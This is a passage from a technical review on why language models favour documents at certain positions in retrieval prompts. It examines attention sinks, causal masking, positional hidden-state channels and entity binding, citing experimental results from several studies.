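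Something must therefore offset the decay near the start of the prompt. The causal mask can do this because it gives early tokens more indirect ways to influence the answer.

A preference for late documents is also weak evidence of attention decay, because other mechanisms can produce it. The state-space models described earlier favoured the last document even though they have no attention that could decay, and in a transformer the last document has an advantage because it can attend to all the others. To separate these causes, researchers have to change a document's position number without moving the document, as later experiments on Mistral-7B do.

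## Do attention sinks cause models to answer from the first passage?

Attention sinks may contribute to the preference for document 1, but the evidence so far suggests they explain only a small part of it. A sink is a token, usually the first in the prompt, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. That token is rarely part of document 1, so a sink can favour the document only indirectly. In a test on prompts of 20 documents, weakening one such indirect effect removed at most a fifth of the gap between the first and tenth positions.

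### Why sinks form

A head's attention weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the prompt matches its query. Suppose a head attends to one token from each of three documents, and all three match poorly, with logits of −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so each token still receives a third of the attention, and the head copies irrelevant content.

Adding a fourth token with a logit of 3 and a very short value vector gives the head a sink. This token receives 98% of the attention, and because its value vector is so short, the head copies almost nothing. If one of the documents is relevant and its logit rises to 6, that document receives 95% of the attention and the head works normally.

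The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token cannot attend to any other token, so attention never adds new information to it.

Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023, while trying to save memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the model worse, and that keeping a few of the first tokens as well recovered much of the lost performance, even though those tokens carried little meaning.

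*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) traces the first token's high attention logits in Llama 3 8B to the direction of its key, which is nearly the same as that of the other tokens' queries. From about the second layer on, the first token's hidden state is far larger than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much smaller, so heads copy little from it.

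To measure how common sinks are, Gu and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks appear even in random text, so they do not depend on meaning. They disappear from three of the models when every token is the same, because all the tokens have the same hidden state and share the attention the first would have received. GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a position vector to each token, which makes the first one distinct. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink partly to the way its first layer transforms this vector.

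Sinks also depend on training. In Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw them emerge between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Sinks did not appear when there was too little training data. They also did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight without making the weights sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the same explanation by proving that any softmax model must form a sink to succeed on a task where it has to combine information at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. A model with ReLU attention, which can set every weight to zero, can succeed without one.

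### Why a sink does not favour document 1 by itself

Some researchers treat attention sinks and primacy bias as nearly the same thing. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) attributes the bias towards initial tokens largely to sinks, and Herasimchyk and colleagues list "attention sinks" as another name for primacy bias in their review of earlier work. But the first token in a RAG prompt is usually a start marker that the software adds, or the first word of the instructions, rather than part of the first passage.

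Within one head, a sink also reduces the attention to every document by the same proportion, because the ratio between two attention weights depends only on their own logits. If a sink takes 30% of the attention, each document keeps 70% of what it would have received without the sink, and the documents' ranking by attention stays the same.

Sinks can still leave little attention for useful text. In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on conversations that included tool outputs. In a 4,096-token example, five sink tokens received 30.1% of the attention, while the prompts and tool outputs together received 13.5%. They then developed a training method that, among other changes, let context tokens attend to one another in both directions. It cut the sink's attention by a factor of 529 and raised accuracy on a long-context reasoning test by 10 to 14 points over ordinary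 fine-tuning. This suggests that models can use long texts better with weaker sinks, but the gain may come from the method's other changes, and higher overall accuracy does not show that the first passage lost its advantage.

### What the sink contains

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested whether sinks gather information from the rest of the text. They took 64 Wikipedia excerpts on four topics and trained a simple classifier to identify the topic from the hidden state at each position. At the positions that received the most attention, all in Qwen-2.5-3B, the classifier was 21.9% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Its highest accuracy, 41.5%, came from a position in Mistral-7B that received, on average, no more than 0.4% of any head's attention.

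In Llama and Mistral, the start marker is the same in every prompt and attends only to itself, so its hidden state is also the same and carries no information about the prompt's content. The classifier still scored 34% when predicting the topic from Mistral's start marker, so the best score of 41.5% may also be partly due to chance.

Qwen does not automatically add a start marker to its input, and its attention sink is whatever token comes first. In two heads of its fifth layer, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of each head's output. These heads pass on information from the sink, but that information is about the first token, not the first document.

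The sink also follows the start marker. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to position 8 (counting from zero) in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, the sink appeared there in both models and received more than 90% of the attention in the strongest head. When they replaced Llama's marker with a random uncommon word, less than 5% of the attention went to the start. This result is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that sinks still appear in 91% of Llama 3 8B's heads when the input is random text. The two papers use different models and measures, and neither resolves the conflict.

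### Indirect routes to document 1

An attention sink could make document 1 look favoured when researchers average attention over each document's tokens. Suppose a prompt has no instructions or start marker, so the sink, its first token, belongs to document 1. If the sink takes 30% of the attention and the rest is spread evenly over 20 documents of 100 tokens each, document 1 averages about 0.0034 per token and the others 0.00035. This tenfold difference comes entirely from one token. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem in their main measurement by putting the question before the documents. The attention basin that Yi and colleagues found disappeared when they removed the document boundaries. The prompt still had a first token, so a sink alone cannot have produced the basin.

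Attention might also spill over from the sink to nearby tokens. Bae and colleagues studied a type of softmax that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS uses, in which each head has a learned constant b:

attention weight: a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / (exp b + Σ exp s(i, l))

With a softmax that lets attention weights sum to less than 1, no real token has to serve as the sink. In a 1-billion-parameter model with this softmax, the first real token still received substantial attention, though less than usual. The effect extends only to that token, and document 1 usually starts several dozen tokens into the prompt.

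A third possibility is that the sink gives other tokens information about their position. Because the start marker's value vector is always the same, the amount of it that a token copies can indicate that token's position. Suppose the marker always gets 900 times the weight of any other token. The 100th token then puts 90% of its attention on the marker, but the 2,000th puts only 31% there, because its attention is spread over many more tokens.

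Ruscio and colleagues looked for such a signal by measuring how much of the variation in attention logits depended on the tokens' absolute positions, after accounting for the distance between them. Averaged over heads, this share was under 2% in all three models. It was 25 to 31% when the attending token was among the first five, about 3% when it was between the 13th and 25th, and 0.3% when it was after the 200th.

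Part of the signal comes from the start marker. With the causal mask removed, replacing the marker's input vector in Llama-3.2-3B reduced the remaining signal at the first five tokens by 40%. However, switching off the 52 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attended most to the sink reduced the overall signal by only 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads. Ruscio and colleagues did not measure the effect on answers. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a signal this weak at the 200th token seems unlikely to determine which document the final token attends to, although hidden dimensions that track position might carry a stronger signal.

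### Weakening the link to the first token

Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias* that tokens which attend strongly to the initial token later receive more attention themselves, perhaps because their hidden states become more like the sink's. Tokens in document 1 have few other tokens to attend to, so they give more attention to the initial token than tokens in document 20 do.

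Their proof of this last step has an error. A minimum weight on every other token sets an upper limit on the initial token's share, not the lower limit they state. This upper limit falls as the text gets longer, which fits their argument but does not prove it.

Their experiments, which used 200 questions with ten documents each, are more informative. When they weakened the attention that tokens in the first two documents gave to the initial token, those documents contained fewer of the tokens that the model attended to most when it began its answer. When they strengthened that attention in the fifth and sixth documents, those documents contained more of these tokens. The results were similar in Llama 2, Vicuna and Tulu models with 7 billion parameters.

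Qiang and colleagues then turned this into a method for improving accuracy, which weakens the link in documents that receive a lot of attention and strengthens it in the others. They applied it only in some layers, because the middle layers gave the best results. On the 2,655 *Lost in the Middle* questions with 20 documents, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Model | Link to initial token | Gold 1st | Gold 5th | Gold 10th | Gold 15th | Gold 20th | 1st minus 10th |
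|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 38.6 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 40.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rescaled | 41.7 | 33.0 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 44.1 | 6.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | Unchanged | 61.8 | 50.8 | 44.1 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 17.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | Rescaled | 60.7 | 52.0 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 14.1 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Unchanged | 45.9 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 32.4 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Rescaled | 45.0 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 47.0 | 12.9 |
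| Qwen1.5 7B | Unchanged | 73.2 | 56.9 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Rescaled | 73.0 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 14.8 |

In Vicuna, Tulu and Qwen, the advantage of the first position over the tenth shrank by 13 to 20%. Most of the change came from higher accuracy in the middle positions, while accuracy in the first position fell by about a point at most. Llama had the largest average gain, 3.6 points, but it improved by similar amounts at every position, so its U-shaped curve hardly changed.

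The method's results matched the prediction better when Llama had to find the partner of a given identifier in a list of 50 pairs. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 71.6% for the first pair and rose from 20.0% to 25.6% for the thirtieth, but it was still 46 percentage points higher for the first pair.

The sink may account for more of the gap than these numbers show, because stronger rescaling might have removed more of it. The method also weakens the link in documents near the end that receive a lot of attention, so it does not target primacy alone.

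The method changes the weight on the initial token and leaves the others unchanged, so the weights no longer sum to 1. When Qiang and colleagues forced them to sum to 1 again, accuracy dropped from 34.3% to 25.4%. In the version that worked, the only direct change was how much of the initial token's value vector each document token copied. Although this vector is small, copying it seems to affect how much attention a token receives in later layers.

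### Disrupting sinks in models trained on word lists

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, removed sinks more forcefully. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using tasks from research on human memory:

- **Free recall:** the model repeats the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally.
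- **Running span:** the model repeats the last *n* words, with *n* between 1 and 7. If all values of *n* are equally common, the last word is always needed and the seventh from last only one time in seven.
- **Combined:** the model does both.

After training on free recall, all three models repeated the lists almost perfectly and tended to start with the first word, even though the training answers were in random order and so did not reward starting there. Training on running span produced a recency effect. Training on the combined task gave both GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama remained almost perfect but started its recall from either end of the list.

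The researchers then applied dropout, which randomly blocks part of the attention, to layers with a head that gave the first token more than 80% of its attention on average. On free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, but most for the first word. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that attention sinks support primacy and help models retrieve information from the whole list. In GPT-2 Small, applying dropout to attention at the first token harmed recall across the whole list, while applying it at any other position harmed recall only of nearby words. This supports the second conclusion better than the first, because the dropout affected whole layers, including any heads that copied early words without relying on the sink.

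Sinks may not be necessary for primacy either. A recurrent network, which processes the list one word at a time, also showed strong primacy in free recall. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets words attend in both directions, showed none. This suggests that processing the list in order is enough to produce primacy, although the state-space models in Behera and colleagues' study also process text in order and showed no primacy with retrieved documents.

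### The case for a learned preference

Salvatore and colleagues see the U-shaped curve as a reasonable adaptation to training. Some tasks require information from anywhere in a text and others mostly require recent information, and a model trained on both comes to favor the beginning and end of the text. They found the same pattern when models completed a sequence of symbols, a task closer to ordinary language-model training. The pattern was much weaker in Llama than in the GPT-2 models.

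The small networks of Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence. When the useful item in the training data was always either first or last, the networks with positional encoding learned to favour both positions, the first slightly more. The U-shaped curve did not appear when the item was always first, always in the middle, always last or equally likely to be anywhere. Sinks formed even in a network trained on data of this last kind, so a sink is not enough to produce the full curve.

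Qiang and colleagues suggest that important information in real text often comes at the beginning and end, so attending to those places could be the best strategy. A news story, for example, puts its main facts first, and the sentence just before a question often helps to answer it. Hsieh and colleagues also allow that positional attention bias may be beneficial.

The idea that models learn positional bias from training explains recency better than primacy. Models trained on running span, a task that rewards attention to the end, favoured the end. Models trained on free recall favoured the beginning, even though that task rewards every position equally. Wu and colleagues' networks also favoured the beginning after training on unbiased data, and Chowdhury found that early tokens had more influence than middle ones even before training. The architecture must therefore help to create primacy,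 even if training strengthens it.

### Separating learned from architectural bias

The explanations make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run on a full-size model:

| Experiment | If sinks cause the preference for document 1 | If the causal mask causes it directly | If training data causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the start marker to just before document 3 | The preference moves to document 3 | It stays with document 1 | It stays with document 1 |
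| Train with a softmax that needs no sink token | It weakens | It stays | It stays |
| Train on text where useful information is equally common everywhere | It stays, if sinks still form | It stays | It disappears |
| Test the model repeatedly during training | It appears when sinks form | It is there as soon as the model can answer | It grows as the model learns where useful information tends to be |

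The third experiment tests most directly whether the bias is learned. At small scale, the primacy bias persisted. Repeating the experiment with a language model would be expensive, and researchers would first have to work out where useful information appears in ordinary text.

A clear result for one cause would not rule out the others. In Wu and colleagues' networks, biased data produced a preference even without a causal mask, as long as the network had positional encoding. A pretrained language model has a causal mask and may well have learned from biased text, so removing either cause might leave much of the preference intact.

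## Which hidden dimensions carry position, and do they change the answer?

In several models, single dimensions of the hidden state rise or fall steadily with token position, and changing one of them can move attention away from the start of the prompt and change accuracy. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed this with eight models from 2023 and early 2024 in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. The effect was large for lists of random identifiers but mostly small for documents. Other work suggests that models spread positional information over many dimensions.

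### Attention to 50 pairs of random strings

Yu and colleagues first gave Mistral-7B the paired-identifier task described earlier, with 50 pairs of random strings. The prompt stopped just before the answer, so the model had to predict the start of the answer at the prompt's last token. For each pair, they averaged the attention weights from that token to the pair's tokens. The gold pair is the one that contains the answer.

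In the early layers, the last token attended mostly to the start or end of the list, wherever the gold pair was. From about layer 14 of 32, attention also followed the gold pair, most clearly in layers 15 to 20. Even in those layers, the gold pair received less attention in the middle of the list than at either end, and the shortfall grew as the list got longer.

When Yu and colleagues looked at the heads of layer 15 separately, attention followed the gold pair in only some of them, and those heads also gave it less attention when it was in the middle. Attention also affected the answers, since doubling the attention weights on the gold pair's tokens when it was 25th raised accuracy.

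### Making a middle pair resemble the first

To find out why layers 15 to 20 attend less to the middle, Yu and colleagues left the gold pair where it was and changed one source of positional information at a time:

| Change to the gold pair | Layers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its tokens can attend only to the pair itself and to the first token of the prompt | 2 to 8 | Attention and accuracy rise, and attention in the middle nearly matches the beginning |
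| It gets the position numbers of the last pair | All | Attention rises somewhat, but accuracy hardly reaches the level of the two ends |
| It gets the position numbers of the first pair | All | Attention and accuracy fall if the pair is near the end |

The researchers call the first change a crop mask. The paper's appendix gives the layers as 1 to 8. The first pair in a list has almost nothing before it to attend to, and the crop mask puts a middle pair in the same situation.

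Layers 15 to 20 kept their ordinary mask and position numbers, so the last token could attend to the same tokens at the same distances as before. The cause of the extra attention must therefore have reached these layers through the hidden states. By contrast, changing position numbers only in the early layers left attention in the later ones almost unchanged, so the effect of position numbers seems to stay within each layer.

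The two changes to the position numbers also provide the test of RoPE that was missing earlier, because they change a pair's apparent distance from the question without moving the pair. Assigning the pair a number closer to the question's helped, and assigning a more distant one hurt, so RoPE pulls Mistral-7B towards late material. But the crop mask had a larger effect.

However, the crop mask changes more than position. The 26th pair's tokens normally take in information from 25 irrelevant pairs. Blocking this may make them match the question better simply because their hidden states contain less unrelated material. The gold pair was also the only one cropped, so it may have stood out from the rest. Cropping a wrong pair would help rule out the first explanation, and cropping every pair would help rule out the second. Wang and colleagues came closest to cropping every pair when they cut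 the attention between two candidate answers, which had opposite effects in Llama and Qwen.

### Searching for a positional channel

A channel is one of the numbers in a hidden state, and a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 of them per token. Yu and colleagues call a channel positional if its value h(p) always rises or always falls as the position p increases. Real text makes every channel fluctuate, so their search looks for an approximate trend:

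1. Average the hidden states over 2,000 random strings, each 1,000 tokens long. The strings have no content in common, so mostly the effect of position remains.
2. Fit a cubic curve to each channel in each layer, leaving out the first 30 tokens because their values are often huge. Keep the channels whose curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers.
3. Add up the squared second derivative, ∫ |h″(p)|² dp, which is small for a smooth curve, and keep the ten smoothest channels.
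4. Scale each of the ten in turn and choose the one with the lowest loss on 100 examples of the identifier task. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the right answer.

The search takes about ten minutes, while testing every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days. The search selected channel 213 in Mistral-7B, 1,081 in Qwen1.5-7B, and 2,393 in both Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

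Each model has positional channels besides these, since dozens or hundreds usually pass the second step. For MPT-30B, the researchers scaled channel 6,926 but used channel 1,942 to illustrate the trend. The requirement to pass in a quarter of the layers is also weaker than it seems, because the residual connection carries each channel's value from one layer to the next.

### How the causal mask leaves a trace of position

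The trend in channel 213 comes mainly from the causal mask. Lowering the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600 by 200 barely changed the channel's values, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 tokens made them drop sharply. A small Llama-style model without positional encoding also has a positional channel.

Models without a causal mask show the same pattern. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) studied encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. In a version with RoPE, the hidden states accounted for only 6 to 32% of the variation in token position, depending on the layer. They accounted for 97 to 99% in the early layers of a version that encoded absolute position.

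Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Behind RoPE* how a causal mask can create such a signal in a network with no learned parameters and no positional encoding. They assume that the input vectors all have length 1 and are unrelated to one another. The first layer adds to each vector a weighted average of that vector and all earlier ones. This average gets shorter as it includes more unrelated vectors, so later tokens' vectors grow less. By their formula, the first token's vector grows to length 2, the tenth's to about 1.26 and the hundredth's to about 1.03.

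The next layer rescales all vectors to the same length before comparing them. Before rescaling, a query has the same expected dot product with every earlier key. Keys closer to the query have shorter vectors, so dividing by their length gives them higher scores. In this simple case, the mask favours late tokens within a layer, although across many layers it gives early tokens more routes to influence the answer.

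Training can change this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, Kim and colleagues found an uneven effect of position, beyond that of distance, which emphasized the first few keys. It shifted attention logits by up to about 1 in either direction, compared with a typical logit range of −10 to 10. A shift of 1 multiplies the ratio between two attention weights by 2.7, more than the invented 0.8 advantage did in the first section. Kim and colleagues leave open whether this effect changes performance.

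### What scaling a channel does to attention

If a positional channel biases attention, shrinking it should reduce the bias. Yu and colleagues multiply channel t by a factor s when they compute the last token's query and the keys it is compared with:

q̄(last) = R(last) W_Q f(h(last))

k̄(j) = R(j) W_K f(h(j))

new attention logit = q̄(last) · k̄(j) / √d

Here h is the hidden state, f multiplies channel t by s and leaves the others unchanged, W_Q and W_K are the model's learned matrices, and R is the RoPE rotation. The value vectors and the attention weights of all other tokens stay the same. The method works only in the middle layers, such as 10 to 25 of 32. The researchers found these limits by trial and error, because scaling the channel everywhere made the output unstable.

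In an invented example, each document is one token with two channels, c for how well it matches the question and p for position. The query is fixed at (1, −2), with the division by √d already included, so the logit is c − 2sp. The table gives the attention weights for four values of s:

| | c | p | s = 1 (unchanged) | s = 0.5 | s = 0 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 (distractor) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
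| Document 2 (gold) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Document 3 (distractor) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The unchanged positional channel gives document 1 more attention than the gold document. Halving the channel reverses their order, and setting it to zero makes attention depend only on relevance. Multiplying it by −1 reverses the bias, so document 3 gets more attention than document 1 despite being less relevant.

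In a real model the channel also affects the query, so the logit has three parts:

logit = A + sB + s²C

A does not involve the channel, B involves it in only one of the query and the key, and C involves it in both. Multiplying the channel by −1 reverses the sign of B but leaves C unchanged, and only multiplying it by 0 removes both.

Two experiments suggest that real models behave much like the example. In the first, Yu and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from channel 213 for all tokens of one pair, in layers 15 to 20 of Mistral-7B. That pair then received more attention than the first pair, both when they changed the 26th pair, which was the gold one, and when they changed the 36th, which was not. The channel can therefore draw attention to a pair regardless of its content. But they measured only attention, so we can't tell whether the model would have answered from the 36th pair. Subtracting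 0.3 may also have changed the channel more than a difference in position would.

The second experiment varied the factor for channel 2,393 of Vicuna-7B. Factors above 1 moved attention towards the beginning of the list and negative factors moved it towards the end. Attention was most even with factors between −1 and 0.5, and average accuracy peaked in the same range. This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because the bias shifted in both directions as the factor changed.

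### Accuracy after scaling

The main test of the method used 140 pairs of identifiers, with the gold pair at five depths from the start (0%) to the end (100%) of the list. Accuracy in per cent for four of the eight models was as follows:

| Model | Channel | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Unchanged | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 82.3 |
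| Gemma 1.1 7B | Scaled | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| MPT-30B | Unchanged | 71.4 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| MPT-30B | Scaled | 99.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | Unchanged | 98.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Scaled | 95.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 20.4 | 31.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Scaled | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 53.9 |

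Gemma and MPT had the largest average gain, 15.2 points each. Gemma's U-shaped curve almost disappeared, which is the strongest support for the idea that one channel can carry much of the bias.

The other models' results are harder to explain this way. Yu and colleagues conclude that positional channels make models focus too much on the beginning, but scaling MPT's channel raised accuracy by 28 to 31 points at the first two depths and lowered accuracy at the end. MPT's channel seems to have favoured late pairs, as the mask does in Kim and colleagues' simple network. Llama 2 13B lost 33 points at the beginning and gained nothing elsewhere. Mistral-7B's average accuracy stayed at 94.2%, although many of the experiments behind the method used that model.

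The gains were smaller in most models on questions with 20 documents, which are closer to what a RAG system does:

| Model | Average over five positions, unchanged | Scaled | Gold 10th, unchanged | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.3 | 40.6 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 28.0 | 34.6 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50.2 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 56.8 | 58.3 | 52.2 | 53.6 |
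| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.2 |

When the gold document was in tenth place, accuracy rose about as much as it did on average across all five positions, so the method helped the middle position little more than the others. In Gemma and Mistral, accuracy at the tenth position was already no worse than average without the method. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from correcting position bias.

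### Side effects

Yu and colleagues checked whether scaling damaged other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by less than 0.2 points in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. On a task of putting events in chronological order, Vicuna and Qwen1.5 scored the same as before and Mistral gained a point. But performance fell considerably when the channel was badly chosen or the scaling factor was too large.

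On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks, average scores stayed the same or rose by up to 1.3 points, but scores on multi-document question answering fell in five of the eight models and rose in three. The largest change was in Llama 2 13B, which fell from 14.6 to 9.6 on those tasks but rose from 21.4 to 30.6 on questions about a single document.

The researchers also note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are almost perfect at long-context retrieval, so the method may not improve them further on the usual tests. These models may still have position bias, since Liu, Gu and colleagues found large gaps in vision-language models of this generation when the distractors were hard.

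### Does position explain the gains?

The last step of the search selects a channel because scaling it lowers the loss, so a gain in accuracy does not by itself show that position was responsible. Yu and colleagues repeated the 20-document test with parts of the search left out, which gives a partial check:

| Version of the method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
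| No scaling | 31.3 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| Full method | 40.6 | 52.7 | 34.6 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Without checking for a steady rise or fall | 40.6 | 51.8 | 34.6 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Without checking smoothness | 40.6 | 52.7 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Without checking loss | 30.1 | 51.8 | 26.5 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Scaling the two best channels | 37.2 | 50.8 | 31.7 | 60.1 | 57.2 |

Without the loss check, Llama and Gemma did worse than with no scaling, so a smooth positional trend does not guarantee that a channel matters to the answer. Scaling a second channel also reduced the gain in every model, though it should have increased the gain if each positional channel simply added bias. Gemma's result without the smoothness check supports the positional account somewhat better, because scaling a channel with a rougher trend brought no gain even though the search had chosen it for its low loss.

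The best factor was 0 in five of the eight models, but −1 in both Llama 2 models. A factor of −1 reverses the channel's direct effect instead of removing it. This reversal could compensate for bias from other sources, so the size of the gain does not measure how much of the original bias came from that channel.

The method alters only the last token's attention, so it also leaves out any effect that positional channels have when the documents' tokens attend to one another. Compared with the full method, extending the scaling to all tokens raised Llama 2 7B's average further, to 44.0%, but lowered the other four models' averages.

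Another limitation is that lists of random identifiers contain no plausible distractors. The 100 examples used to select the channel also came from the identifier task, so the results on documents are the fairer test.

### One channel or many dimensions

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, had used a similar averaging method on about 32,000 ordinary text samples, but kept the whole average at each position instead of looking for single channels. They write the hidden state at position t as

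h(t) = p(t) + c(t)

where p(t) is the average over all the texts and c(t) is the rest, which depends on what the text says. In a version of TinyLlama with RoPE, removing p(t) from queries and keys weakened the attention sink and flattened the decline of attention with distance. So even in a RoPE model, part of that decline can come from positional information in the hidden states.

This positional information depends mainly on the first four tokens. When Dong and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of p(t) from those tokens, the cosine similarity between the new and original positional vectors of tokens after the 256th fell to 0.17, where 1 would mean no change. Removing it from tokens 4 to 256 instead left the similarity at 0.99.

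A model may not need dedicated dimensions to encode position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) reports that nearby tokens have more similar hidden states than distant ones, in both trained and untrained networks. A model could use these similarities to infer tokens' positions, even if no single dimension rises or falls steadily along the sequence.

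Some positional information is also in the queries and keys themselves. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, found that in a Llama model, the attention logit is close to a simple sum:

logit ≈ f(query, distance) + g(query, key)

The correlation between this sum and the real logits was 0.96. It is this high because, in a few slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, the keys of all tokens are long and point in nearly the same direction, so distance changes the logit by a similar amount whatever the token. This supports the first section's simplification of adding a fixed positional advantage to a document's logit. A positional term could therefore remain even after a hidden channel has been scaled.

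The strongest evidence against a single dimension carrying position comes from Ruscio and colleagues, who measured how much attention logits depend on absolute position. In Llama-3.2-1B, they removed from the hidden states the one direction (a weighted combination of channels) that best predicted position. The dependence fell by only 3%, much less than when they switched off random heads. They conclude that the positional signal in the hidden states is spread over many directions.

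This does not directly contradict the results of Yu and colleagues. Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction at a single layer, so the mask could restore positional information in later layers. They also used texts of only 256 tokens and did not measure answers. The direction that best predicts position may also differ from the one that most affects retrieval. In Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues estimated that hidden states account for about half of the dependence in the first layer and about 90% by layer 25, which would fit a strong effect in layers 15 to 20. But their overall figure for the same model is only 12%, and they do not explain the difference.

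None of these studies repeated the scaling experiment. A useful replication would scale a positional channel in a recent model, using documents with hard distractors, and compare the result with scaling a non-positional channel that was also chosen for its low loss.

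## How does position select one entity rather than another?

In lists of short facts, models find an answer partly by its place in the list, and in the middle of a long list they track that place only roughly. If this also happens with retrieved documents, a model that misses the gold document should tend to answer from the documents next to it. The few studies that trace wrong answers in multi-document prompts suggest that those answers tend to come from the first document instead.

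### Three ways to find a name

A document can contain several names, so attention to the document does not determine which one the model outputs. The model also has to connect each name with its fact. Researchers call this connection binding and study it with prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", where the model has to connect Pete with jam and Ann with pie.

An early explanation was that the model tags each pair with an ID and answers by matching the ID of the entity in the question, as described in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) tested for such IDs by adding vectors to hidden states. Giving the second pair the same ID as the first made the model confuse the two.

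Those prompts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that models combine three routes to the answer:

- **By place (positional):** the model works out that pie is in the second pair, then takes the person from the second pair.
- **By word (lexical):** the model looks for whatever is bound to the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", the token "pie" already carries information about Ann, who came just before it, so the final token can find "pie" by searching for Ann.
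- **By pointer (reflexive):** the token "pie" carries a pointer back to "Ann". The word "pie" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the final token, which follows it to "Ann".

The causal mask makes the pointer necessary. To answer "Who loves pie?", the word route would need information about pie at the token "Ann", but "Ann" comes before "pie" and so cannot attend to it.

### Telling the routes apart

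In an ordinary prompt, all three routes lead to the same word, so the output does not show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions. They ran a model on two prompts and replaced a hidden state in the first run with the matching one from the second. Any change in the output shows what information that hidden state carried.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
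|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

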